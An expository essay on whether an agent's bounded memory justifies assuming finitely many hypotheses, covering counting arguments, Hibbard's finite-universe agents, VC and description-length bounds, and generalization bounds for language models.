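# Does bounded memory justify assuming finitely many hypotheses?

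## The argument from bounded memory to finitely many hypotheses

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how a system can learn to predict or act well in a world it does not know beforehand. Its theorems often start from a list of hypotheses about the world, and many require that list to be finite. Theorists who want to apply these theorems to real machines can argue that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can write down only finitely many descriptions of the world, so a finite list can include everything the machine could believe. The counting is sound, but whether this justifies the assumption is less clear, because a finite list may contain no decent model of the world or may be too long for any learner to work through.

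An agent is anything that alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and its environment is whatever produces the observations. A hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that a learner can end up using, or for which a theorem guarantees success. The prior is the weight the learner gives each hypothesis before it sees any data.

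Suppose an agent forecasts the flips of a coin that its actions don't affect. The three hypotheses in its class are that the coin lands heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, regardless of earlier flips. The agent has no reason to prefer any of them, so each gets a prior weight of 1/3. It then sees three heads in a row, which the hypotheses assign probabilities of 1/64, 8/64 and 27/64. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to one, giving 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36. The agent's forecast for a fourth head is the weighted average of the three hypotheses' probabilities of heads, about 0.68. A hypothesis can also depend on past flips, such as "the coin always lands on the opposite side from last time", though this agent's class does not include that one.

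### The premises and the count

The argument runs as follows.

1. The agent stores its model of the world as a string of bits.
2. The agent's storage never exceeds M bits, where M is a fixed number.
3. The agent always reads a given string in the same way, so that each string stands for at most one hypothesis.

There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^M of length M. The agent can therefore describe at most 2^(M+1) − 1 hypotheses, which is 2,047 for M = 10. The true number is usually lower, because some strings don't describe a hypothesis and different strings can describe the same one.

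Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives an early version of this reasoning, applied to whole programs instead of world-models. Their example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so the machine can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) instead derives a finite limit from the information capacity of the observable universe.

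### Where the premises can fail

Analog storage would break the premise that the model is a string. If an agent could record a coin's bias as the exact position of a needle on a dial, one dial could distinguish uncountably many hypotheses. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) sets this possibility aside for engineered agents, because a computer of finite capacity can neither memorize histories of arbitrary length nor manipulate real numbers to infinite precision. A less obvious exception is an agent with no world-model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future reward directly and never represents the environment. Such an agent can still store only finitely many strings, but those strings are not hypotheses about observations, so they do not supply the hypothesis class that a theorem about environments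 needs.

An agent can get around a limit on its internal memory by storing information in its surroundings. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) defines a computational agent as a finite set of internal states together with a rule for perceiving and altering its surroundings. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, fits this definition if its finite part is the agent and its endless tape is part of the world. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, reduce to finite-state transducers when they have finite-precision weights and a finite context window. These transducers are machines with a fixed number of internal states that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. The reduction fails if the network can also write to and read from a file of unlimited length, so the argument must count the file as part of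 M. Memory that keeps growing raises a similar problem, because it is finite on any given day but no single M bounds it for all days.

Russell and Subramanian build constant reading into their definitions, where a machine's architecture is a "fixed interpreter" for its programs. Without that requirement, ten bits of memory may not limit the number of hypotheses an agent uses over its lifetime. Suppose the agent reads the string 0000000001 as an instruction to adopt whatever forecasting rule its designers have most recently posted on a server. On any given day it still has at most 2,047 hypotheses to choose from, but the designers can always post a new rule.

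This complication does not change the count, but a string can describe a hypothesis that the agent is unable to use, because following a rule can take more memory than storing its description. "Forecast heads with a probability equal to the share of heads so far" is a short rule, but to follow it the agent must keep a tally of heads and a tally of flips. After a million flips each tally may take 20 bits, and the tallies keep growing. An agent with M bits eventually runs out of room and from then on follows some other rule, perhaps one in which the counters stick at their highest value.

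### Counting machines instead of descriptions

Working memory is counted separately, by its number of internal states. A K-state machine has K internal states, and its output and next state depend only on its present state and its input. The LessWrong post *realizability for finite state reactive agents* presents a deterministic version as a minimal agent, which observes, updates its internal memory and then acts.

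Suppose the machine always starts in the same state, can receive O different observations and can take A different actions. It is completely described by a table with one entry for each combination of state and observation. The table has KO entries, and each specifies one of K next states and one of A actions, so there are KA possibilities per entry and (KA)^(KO) possible tables. With two states, two actions and two observations, that is 4^4 = 256. Different tables can produce the same behavior. For example, in 64 of the 256 tables the machine never leaves its starting state, and these 64 produce only four distinct behaviors. When the machine serves as a hypothesis about the environment, its inputs are actions and its outputs are observations, so A and O are swapped in the formula.

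This count holds only if the outputs are deterministic. Abel and colleagues define a bounded agent as one with finitely many states, but they let it choose actions at random with any probabilities. Even one-state machines are then infinite in number, because the probability of choosing a given action can be any number from 0 to 1. To make the count finite again, one has to restrict the probabilities to a finite list, such as whole percentages.

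*Mixing Complexity and its Applications to Neural Networks* (2017) treats a learning algorithm with s bits of memory as a graph with 2^s points, one for each possible content of the memory, in which every new example moves the learner from one point to another. A machine with ten bits of working memory therefore has 1,024 states. With two actions and two observations, there are 2,048^2,048, or 2^22,528, such machines. The same ten bits, used to store descriptions, gave only 2,047 hypotheses. The counts differ because it takes 22,528 bits to write down an arbitrary table for a 1,024-state machine. An agent with ten bits in total could be any of these machines, but it could not describe most of them. Anyone who argues from "M bits" to "finitely many hypotheses" therefore has to specify whether M limits the agent's working memory or the length of its descriptions.

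### Finite, countable and uncountable classes

A class is finite if a list of its members comes to an end. It is countably infinite if the list never ends but every member has a numbered place on it, as with computer programs of any length. It is uncountable if no list can include every member, as with all possible coin biases between 0 and 1.

If every hypothesis has its own finite string under a fixed reading, the class is at most countable, however long the strings are. The cap on memory then makes the class finite.

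Theorists like finite classes partly because elimination must end. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent that discards each candidate environment once an observation contradicts it. With finitely many candidates, the list must eventually stop changing. A finite class also has a best member, which an infinite class may lack. If the expected scores of the available programs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, every program has a better one after it. Finally, a finite class allows a uniform prior, like the 1/3 for each hypothesis about the coin. Equal weights on an infinite list can't sum to 1, because they add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are not.

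Theorists assume finitely many hypotheses largely for convenience. In the definitions that Kim and Lee use for general reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward in almost any environment), the class of hypotheses is countable, so it can be infinite, and each member has a positive weight, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Sunehag and Hutter extend their own results to compact classes. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any desired precision, finitely many members come close to all the rest. For example, fifty coin biases spaced two percentage points apart put every possible bias within one point of a member. For some purposes, then, a theorist doesn't need to assume finitely many hypotheses or appeal to memory.

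### From the count to the theorems

The count alone does not show that theorems about finite classes apply to this agent. Whether they do depends on the answers to four questions, which serve as tests for each case below.

1. Is the class really finite?
2. Does it contain a good enough model of the environment?
3. Does the learner in the theorem fit in the agent's memory?
4. Is the class small enough for the theorem's bound to mean something?

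Many theorems assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the class. A memory limit doesn't guarantee this. If the coin in the example really lands heads 60 percent of the time, the agent's weights will concentrate on 1/2, the nearest of the three hypotheses, and its forecasts will stay about ten percentage points off however long it watches, which may be good enough. If the coin strictly alternates, 1/2 is again the best hypothesis available, but it is useless for predicting the flips, even though a two-state machine would predict every one. Reducing M shrinks the class, which improves a bound that depends on the class's size but also makes it less likely that any member is a good model. At M = 0 the only string is the empty one, so the class has just one member. The difficulty is greatest for an agent that is itself part of the environment. *The World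 Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as an automaton inside a world of necessarily greater capacity.

The argument counts the bits needed to describe one hypothesis, but a learner also needs memory to compare many. An agent with ten bits can describe up to 2,047 hypotheses, and recording whether the data have ruled out each one would take up to 2,047 bits. Real agents therefore hold far fewer hypotheses at a time than they can describe. Better bookkeeping reduces the memory needed. *A General Memory-Bounded Learning Algorithm* (2017) states that a learner can learn any finite class H, over a set X of possible examples, with a number of examples proportional to log |H| and a number of memory bits proportional to log |X| × log |H|. For 1,024 hypotheses and 1,024 possible examples, naming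 a hypothesis takes 10 bits, while learning by this formula takes 100 bits times some constant.

A learner with enough memory to store any one hypothesis may have no practical way to find the true one, however it uses that memory, even if the class is finite and contains the truth. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, considers a learner that must find a hidden string of n bits. Each sample is a random string of n bits plus one bit that records whether the random string and the hidden one have an odd or even number of 1s in common positions. A learner with plenty of memory can store slightly more than n samples and solve them as a system of equations, which takes about n² bits. Raz proves that any learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples exponential in n. For n = 1,000, the hidden string fits in 1,000 bits, but the threshold is 40,000 bits.

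Computing time can be as great an obstacle as storage. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, weighs every computable environment, and no computer can run it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* outlines a computable variant that runs every program up to l bits long, each for at most time t per cycle, and picks the best output. The length limit makes the class finite, but the total time per cycle is 2^l × t. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times the limit for a single program.

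How much the size of the class matters depends on how it enters the bound. If the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the size, as in *A General Memory-Bounded Learning Algorithm*, then a class of 2^40 hypotheses needs about 40 examples, times a constant, and the argument from memory is useful. The bounds are much worse for agents that must act in order to learn. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) give error bounds that grow in proportion to the number of environments, and they note that in general no agent can improve on that rate. A combination lock shows why. Suppose there are 2^40 combinations, and each hypothesis says that a different one opens the lock. A wrong try rules out one hypothesis and reveals nothing about which of the others is true. The class is finite and contains the truth, and the learner needs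 only 40 bits to keep its place, but at one try per second the search could take 35,000 years.

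## Hibbard's agents in a finite universe

Bill Hibbard derives finiteness from physics rather than from the memory of a particular machine. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard proposes removing infinite sets from the definitions of agents and environments. Hibbard argues that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, and that infinite sets therefore only introduce theoretical difficulties that agents in our universe can avoid.

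One of these difficulties affects Hutter's agent AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs for a Turing machine. No general procedure can determine which of these programs eventually stop, so AIXI is uncomputable.

The figure of 10^120 comes from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*. The number of bits a physical system can register is the base-2 logarithm of the number of quantum states available to it. Lloyd calculates that matter and energy in the observable universe could register about 10^90 bits. Including gravity raises the total to about 10^120, though Lloyd cautions that an accurate figure requires a full quantum theory of gravity. The larger limit grows with the square of the universe's age. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard therefore allows 10^124 bits, which is enough for the next trillion years, and adds that any larger finite number would work as well.

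### The rule for choosing a model

Hibbard's agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and it runs for at most T time steps. Its hypotheses are "finite stochastic programs". *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes these as programs in an ordinary programming language, restricted so that the size of every array is fixed in advance, no function can call itself, and the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop begins. The programs can also draw random numbers. Every program stops, and its total memory use is known before it runs.

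After each step the agent picks a single program as its model of the environment. The score of a program q, given the history h of actions and observations so far, is

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the length of q in bits. The agent adopts the program with the highest score. The second factor is the prior, and it halves with every extra bit of length.

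Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. One program produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, whatever the agent does. It gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the program is 5 bits long, its score is 0.128/2⁵ = 0.004. A 9-bit program that always produces 1, 0, 1 gives the history a probability of 1, but its score is only 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. The agent therefore prefers the shorter program, even though the longer one fits the data perfectly.

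### A finite search through an infinite list

This rule does not need a finite hypothesis class. Each program uses finite memory, but there is no longest program, so there are infinitely many programs. The agent can still find the best one in finitely many steps.

Suppose the agent has found a program with a score of 2^(−30). Any program of 31 bits or more has a prior weight of at most 2^(−31), and the probability it assigns to the history can't exceed 1, so its score is at most 2^(−31). The agent therefore only has to check programs of up to 30 bits, of which there are at most about two billion. Hibbard proves that this search always has a starting point, because some program lists the observations so far. If that program is n bits long, its score is 2^(−n), and the agent can ignore all programs longer than n bits.

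The agent must search further when the world is less predictable. If a coin strictly alternates and a 30-bit program predicts every flip, that program's score stays at 2^(−30), and the agent never has to consider programs longer than 30 bits. If the coin is fair, a 20-bit program that gives each side a probability of 1/2 scores 2^(−30) after ten flips but 2^(−120) after a hundred. Unless the flips happen to contain a pattern, no other program does much better, so the agent has to consider more than 10^36 strings. Hibbard acknowledges that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history and that the procedure is not practical.

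The prior also limits how often a long program can outscore the true one. Suppose a 30-bit program generates the observations. Hibbard shows that, at any given time, the chance that a particular 40-bit program has a higher score is at most 2^(30−40), or about one in a thousand. The weights of all programs add up to no more than 1, so the programs far down the list have little total weight. For any small probability, there is therefore a finite set of programs for which the chance that the agent chooses a program outside the set is below that probability.

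An agent that averages the forecasts of all programs, instead of picking the best program, has to add up infinitely many terms. It can't finish the sum, but it can approximate the answer to any desired precision.

### Finiteness from a finite lifetime

Hibbard's limit of T time steps also makes the class finite, regardless of how much memory the agent has. Suppose an agent lives for three steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. In a deterministic environment, the actions so far determine the next observation. There are two possible sequences of actions after one step, four after two and eight after three, or 14 in total. An environment assigns one of two observations to each sequence, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic environments. Memory limits only how many of these the agent can describe, which is at most 2,047 with ten bits.

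For random environments, Hibbard also limits probabilities to a finite set, arguing that a finite universe can represent only finitely many numbers. If the probabilities are whole percentages, the three-step example has 101^14 environments, or about 10^28.

The class of 16,384 contains every deterministic environment, so the problem is realizable if the world is deterministic. Yet an agent that starts with equal weights on all the environments can never learn to predict anything. After two steps, its observations have ruled out all but 4,096 environments. Whichever action it takes next, 2,048 of these produce a 0 and 2,048 produce a 1. The first two observations give it no information about the third, because the class includes every possible continuation. A finite class is therefore not enough for learning. Hibbard's agent can learn because its prior favors short programs, which tend to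 continue earlier patterns.

### Deciding every statement

Hibbard's other reason for avoiding infinite sets concerns agents that reason by logical proof. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove every truth about them if it is consistent. This is a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor and prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Hibbard claims that a theory of agents in a finite universe avoids the problem because it is decidable (a procedure can determine whether any statement in it is true), consistent (it contains no contradictions) and complete (every true statement in it has a proof).

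The method replaces general statements with lists of cases. If x can only be 0, 1 or 2, then "every x has property F" means "0 has F, and 1 has F, and 2 has F". Once every general statement is a list like this, a machine can check the cases one by one.

The claim is correct, but decidability guarantees little when everything is finite. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer note that a machine with a table of all the answers can solve any finite problem quickly, so a fair measure of difficulty has to include the machine's size. They study a decidable logic about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, and show that any circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10^125 gates. Even with gates the size of protons, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. Unlike Hibbard's logic, this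 one has an infinite domain, but they also describe an earlier result by Ehrenfeucht about arithmetic in which every variable has a fixed upper limit. There, too, the necessary circuits grow exponentially with sentence length.

In Hibbard's theory, a statement about every possible state of the universe would become a list of up to 2^(10^120) cases, which is far too long to write down in a universe that holds 10^120 bits. Hibbard suggests using equations and procedures as shortcuts. He also accepts that an agent may not have the resources to decide every statement, so what it can prove may be incomplete.

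### The universe's memory and the agent's memory

An agent inside the universe can't store more than the universe does, so 10^120 bits is a valid but extremely loose upper limit for every agent. Omohundro's *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014) cites Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram, one-liter computer operating at the limits of physics could store 10^31 bits. Real machines store much less. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers in the world in 2001 was 10^21 bits.

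The looseness matters when a theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the class. With 10^120 bits there are about 2^(10^120) possible descriptions. Even if the number of observations a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of that number, it needs on the order of 10^120 observations. By Lloyd's figures, the universe is about 10^60 Planck times old, where a Planck time is about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds. A learner that had made one observation in every Planck time since the Big Bang would therefore have only about 1/10^60 of the data it needed. Guarantees that worsen in proportion to the size of the class would be far weaker still.

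A class that covers every environment possible in a finite universe contains the true one, but Hibbard shows that the agent's highest-scoring program need not be the true program, even in the long run. Under certain conditions, the two programs come to behave very similarly as the history grows. But the universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times in a trillion years, so Hibbard calls any convergence to the true model "purely theoretical".

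The learner is also too large for a fixed memory. The rule scores each program against the whole history, so the agent has to store all of it. If each action and each observation takes one bit, a million-bit memory is full after 500,000 steps, with no room left for the programs. The highest-scoring program may also need more working memory than the agent has, because a program of a few dozen characters can declare an array with 10^30 cells.

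Hibbard writes that the "more serious problems" for agents in our universe are inaccurate environment models and limits on memory and on the speed of real-time reasoning. He does not present finiteness as a solution to these problems.

### An agent that can gain resources

An agent with limited resources can only approximate Hibbard's rule, and it would do better with more memory and speed. It therefore has a reason to acquire them, but it can't easily work out how much they would help. To calculate this directly, it would have to use its current memory to simulate what it would do with a larger one. The simulation would be slow, and the environment would keep changing while it ran.

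Hibbard's solution is an agent that learns about itself from its own record. For each past action, the agent adds up the utility it received from that step onward, giving less weight to later steps. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the history is at each step. The agent inserts these totals into its history as extra observations, then uses the same scoring rule to find a program that explains the enlarged history. That program predicts how much utility tends to follow each action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted utility and doesn't plan further ahead.

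For example, suppose the agent receives a utility of 0.2 at every step until it adds memory, and 0.3 at every step afterward. Each step counts half as much as the one before. An ordinary action well before the upgrade totals about 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, or 0.4, while the upgrade totals 0.6. After several upgrades with similar results, a program that explains the record may predict that another will help too. Hibbard compares this to Ferreira's study of computer chess, which found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. A designer can use the relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

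An agent like this has no fixed M of its own. If its memory for descriptions grows from 10 bits to 11, it can describe at most 4,095 hypotheses instead of 2,047. A theorem about the first 2,047 gives no guarantee for the 2,048 new ones. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard also lets the sets of possible actions and observations grow, so the agent may later make observations that its early hypotheses could not express. The only limit that holds throughout its life is the one for the universe, which is too loose to be useful.

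Hibbard's prior suits a growing list of programs better than equal weights would. Equal weights have to change whenever the list gets longer, but under Hibbard's prior a 9-bit program has a weight of 2^(−9) whether the agent can store 10 bits or 10 million.

### A very large cap on complexity

An argument from online discussions about Solomonoff induction reaches a finite class of hypotheses without any physics. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the method as an attempt to meet two requirements of computability, and shows that the attempt fails. According to the argument, this hardly matters, because people will only ever consider hypotheses of modest length. A theorist could impose a fixed but enormous cap on complexity, keep every hypothesis that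 anyone will ever discuss, and make everything computable. On this view, theorists work with the infinite version only because it is easier to understand and prove things about.

The argument is right that a large enough cap on program length excludes nothing that people would have considered. It is less convincing about computation, because the cap still allows programs that never stop. For any finite list of programs, a table showing which ones stop exists, so the capped method is technically computable, but no general procedure can produce the table. A theorist also needs a limit on running time or a restricted language like Hibbard's.

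Even then, a cap high enough to exclude nothing important is far too high for an exhaustive search. Omohundro estimates that the visible universe could have performed 10^122 operations since the Big Bang, or roughly 2^406. That is too few to try every 500-bit string, which is about as long as a 60-character sentence.

Whether the cap affects a learner's guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose the best hypothesis is 1,000 bits long and has a weight of 2^(−1,000). A learner that averages over all hypotheses by weight then assigns any history at least 2^(−1,000) times the probability that the best hypothesis assigns it. Its total shortfall against that hypothesis is therefore at most 1,000 bits, where each bit halves the probability assigned to what happened. This bound is the same whether the cap is a million bits, a billion bits or absent. If the learner instead gives equal weight to every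 string of up to a billion bits, the bound rises to about a billion bits, even though the best hypothesis is the same.

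## A learner whose parameters are stored in 64 bits

A program that learns d parameters and stores each in 64 bits has at most 2^(64d) different settings. Its hypothesis class is therefore finite, and far smaller than the one derived from the capacity of the universe. Textbooks on learning theory call this step the discretization trick, because it applies a theorem about finite classes to models whose parameters are defined as real numbers. Sutherland (2024), in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, gives almost the same argument from bounded memory and concludes that every hypothesis class used in practice is finite.

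The theorem concerns classification, where a hypothesis assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. The learner receives m labeled examples, drawn independently from the same source. A hypothesis's training error is the share of these examples it mislabels. Its true error is the chance that it mislabels a new example from the source. The learner can measure only the training error, so it needs a bound on the difference between the two.

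### From bits to examples

Suppose first that the learner picks a hypothesis before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the training error and the true error differ by more than ε. That chance is at most

2e^(−2mε²).

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, this is 2e^(−20), or about four in a billion.

Real learners look at the data first and then choose a hypothesis with a low training error. In a large class, some hypotheses may fit the examples by luck. The union bound deals with this problem: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the class H has |H| members, the chance that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most |H| × 2e^(−2mε²). To keep this below a chosen failure probability δ, the learner needs

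m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every gap is at most ε. The hypothesis with the lowest training error is then at most 2ε worse than the best one in the class, because its training error is at most ε too low and the best hypothesis's training error is at most ε too high.

A linear classifier with ten parameters multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. With 64-bit weights, |H| is at most 2^640, so ln|H| is at most about 444. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 22,400 examples. With 8-bit weights, |H| is at most 2^80 and about 3,000 examples are enough.

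This guarantee needs little memory because it covers whichever hypothesis the learner ends up with. The learner can keep one set of weights, which takes 640 bits, and count that set's mistakes without storing the whole class. Finding the best hypothesis can take much more memory. For Raz's hidden string of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 35,000 examples, but Raz's theorem shows that a learner with fewer than 40,000 bits of memory needs exponentially many.

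### Why the number format matters

The sample size calculated for the 64-bit learner is seven times that for the 8-bit one, even though both choose among nearly the same classifiers and finer weights should not make the problem much harder. The difference comes from the union bound, which adds up the hypotheses' chances of failure as if no two ever failed together. But two sets of weights that differ only in the last of 64 bits label almost every input the same way, so a sample that is misleading about one is almost always misleading about the other.

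Sutherland raises this objection too, and shows how much the overcounting increases the number of examples required for a neural network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. Sutherland's version of the bound requires about 28 billion examples to find, with only 50 percent probability, a network within 20 percentage points of the best one.

### Learning with real-valued weights

Linear classifiers are learnable even if their weights are real numbers and the class is infinite. The reason is easier to see with a simpler classifier, which labels a number positive if it lies below some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only 1,001 labelings of 1,000 distinct inputs, because moving the threshold within the gap between two neighboring inputs doesn't change any labels.

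A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members can produce every possible labeling of that set. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single input but no pair, because no threshold labels the smaller number negative and the larger one positive, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers with d weights have VC dimension d.

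A class with VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways once m is larger than d + 1. For ten weights and 2,000 inputs, this is about 2^91, out of 2^2,000 conceivable labelings. The learning proof compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labelings of those 2m inputs then matter, so the union bound can run over labelings instead of hypotheses. One standard version of the result is

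m ≥ (8/ε²) × (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)).

This formula does not depend on the number format, but for the linear classifier with ten weights it gives about 90,000 examples, four times the figure from the discretization trick. The VC proof uses a better count of hypotheses but has larger constants, and it gives the smaller number only if each weight has more than about 260 bits. So the discretization trick is a reasonable way to get a sample size for a small model, even though the model's learnability does not depend on finiteness.

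Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024), in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, also find that finite precision can give better guarantees than VC theory at realistic sample sizes. They consider models whose inputs and outputs lie on a finite grid, and they use the distances between grid points, so that neighboring points count as nearly the same. This gives a family of bounds with an adjustable dimension r. For r = 1, the bound has a very large constant, but four times as much data halves the bound. For r = 10, the constant is typically much smaller, but halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as much data. All the bounds hold at once, so a theorist can use whichever is lowest for a given sample size.

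For classification with two labels, a finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient for learnability. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any learner and any number of examples, there is a problem that some hypothesis in the class solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a true error of 1/8 or more.

### A class that rounding makes learnable

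A hypothesis class with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. For example, the hypothesis with parameter w could take a positive number x and output the sign of sin(wx). If w is π times a number u between 0 and 1, the output at x = 2 depends on the first binary digit of u, with 0 giving plus and 1 giving minus. The output at x = 4 depends on the second digit, at x = 8 on the third, and so on.

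Setting u to 0.0101 in binary, which is 5/16, labels 2, 4 and 8 as plus, minus and plus. The three sines are about 0.92, −0.71 and 1. The final 1 in u keeps the sine at x = 8 from being exactly zero. The same method produces any labeling of any number of powers of two, given enough digits. A learner with a real-valued parameter can therefore fit random labels perfectly, so a training error of zero is no evidence that it will label new inputs correctly.

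If the computer stores u in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 classifiers, so they can't shatter more than 64 inputs. The finite-class formula then gives a sample size of about 2,400 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In this case, bounded memory makes an otherwise unlearnable class learnable.

But rounding also removes hypotheses that the learner may need. Suppose u has 64 binary digits. If x is 2^64 or a higher power of two, ux is a whole number and the sine is zero, so every stored classifier gives the same label. If the true rule uses more digits and the inputs are mostly such large powers, the best stored classifier may do no better than a constant guess, even though the class is finite and takes few examples to learn. Rounding the weights of a linear classifier is usually harmless, because it shifts the boundary between the labels slightly and affects only inputs close to it. So the rounded class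 is a good substitute for the original in the linear case, where the theorist did not need finiteness, but can be a poor one for the sine classifiers, where finiteness is essential.

### What compression can change

The limit of 2^(M+1) − 1 hypotheses still holds if the learner compresses its model. A short file can stand for a much larger model, but the decompression program is fixed, so each file decodes to at most one model. The choice of code only determines which hypotheses get short encodings. Of the 2^1,000 possible settings of a 1,000-bit model, fewer than one in 1,000 can have an encoding shorter than 990 bits, because there are fewer than 2^990 such strings.

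Short names do lead to better guarantees, but not every hypothesis can have one. Suppose that no name is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each name ends. If we write down 0 or 1 for each flip of a fair coin and stop when the result is the name of a hypothesis, the chance of producing a particular name of |h| bits is 2^(−|h|). These chances can't add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality. For example, four hypotheses can have the names 00, 01, 10 and 11. If one of them gets the name 0 instead, at least two of the others need three bits.

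The proof for finite classes divides the failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses. A proof based on description length instead allots δ × 2^(−|h|) to each hypothesis h, so hypotheses with short names get larger shares. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's 2e^(−2mε²) equal to a hypothesis's share and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every hypothesis at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

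true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

The penalty now depends on the length of the chosen hypothesis's name instead of the logarithm of the class size. With 22,400 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 3 percentage points for a 50-bit name, 10 points for a 640-bit name and 39 points for a 10,000-bit name. For a 100,000-bit name it is over 100 points, so the guarantee is empty.

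This proof does not require a maximum name length, so the bound also covers countably infinite classes. Like the cap on program length, a memory limit does not change the guarantee for a short hypothesis.

The theorist must fix the code before seeing the data. Any hypothesis can have a one-bit name in some code, and the bound is valid for that code too. But a learner that found the hypothesis with the lowest training error and only then gave it a one-bit name would get a false guarantee.

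If a hypothesis makes no mistakes on the examples, the bound is tighter. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such hypothesis has a true error of at most

(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A hypothesis with a true error above ε labels all m examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εm). The rest of the proof adds up shares of δ as before. For a 640-bit name and 22,400 examples, the limit is about 2 percent instead of 10.

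The number of hypotheses can also be limited by the length of a short message instead of the learner's whole memory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses this idea to explain why AI research agents overfit so little to validation data, the examples set aside for comparing models. Suppose those data influence the final model only through a message of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a fixed procedure turns each message into one model. Then there are at most about 2^312 possible models. With 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between a model's validation error and its true error is at most about 10 percentage points, however large the model is.

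### Guarantees for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. Researchers call a bound on the loss vacuous if it is no lower than that.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first bounds for language models that beat guessing. Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a limited range, but the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so they capped it by mixing each forecast with a small share of uniform guessing. They treated whole documents as independent examples, and because there are far fewer documents than tokens, they also needed extreme compression. Their method starts from a fixed,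 randomly initialized network and trains only a short list of numbers. A fixed procedure expands this list into adjustments to the network's weights, so the list can serve as the model's name.

For GPT-2 small, a network with 124 million parameters, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token. Without the special training method, the bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. But the compression badly damaged the model. The compressed version had a loss of 10.53 bits on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary one, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

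Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens instead of documents as the data points. The tokens in a document are not independent, so they used an inequality that allows each item in a sequence to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, moderate compression was enough, so they could use existing models with the weights rounded to two bits each. The bounds for the LLaMA2 models were 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing. They proved that the 7-billion-parameter model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time.

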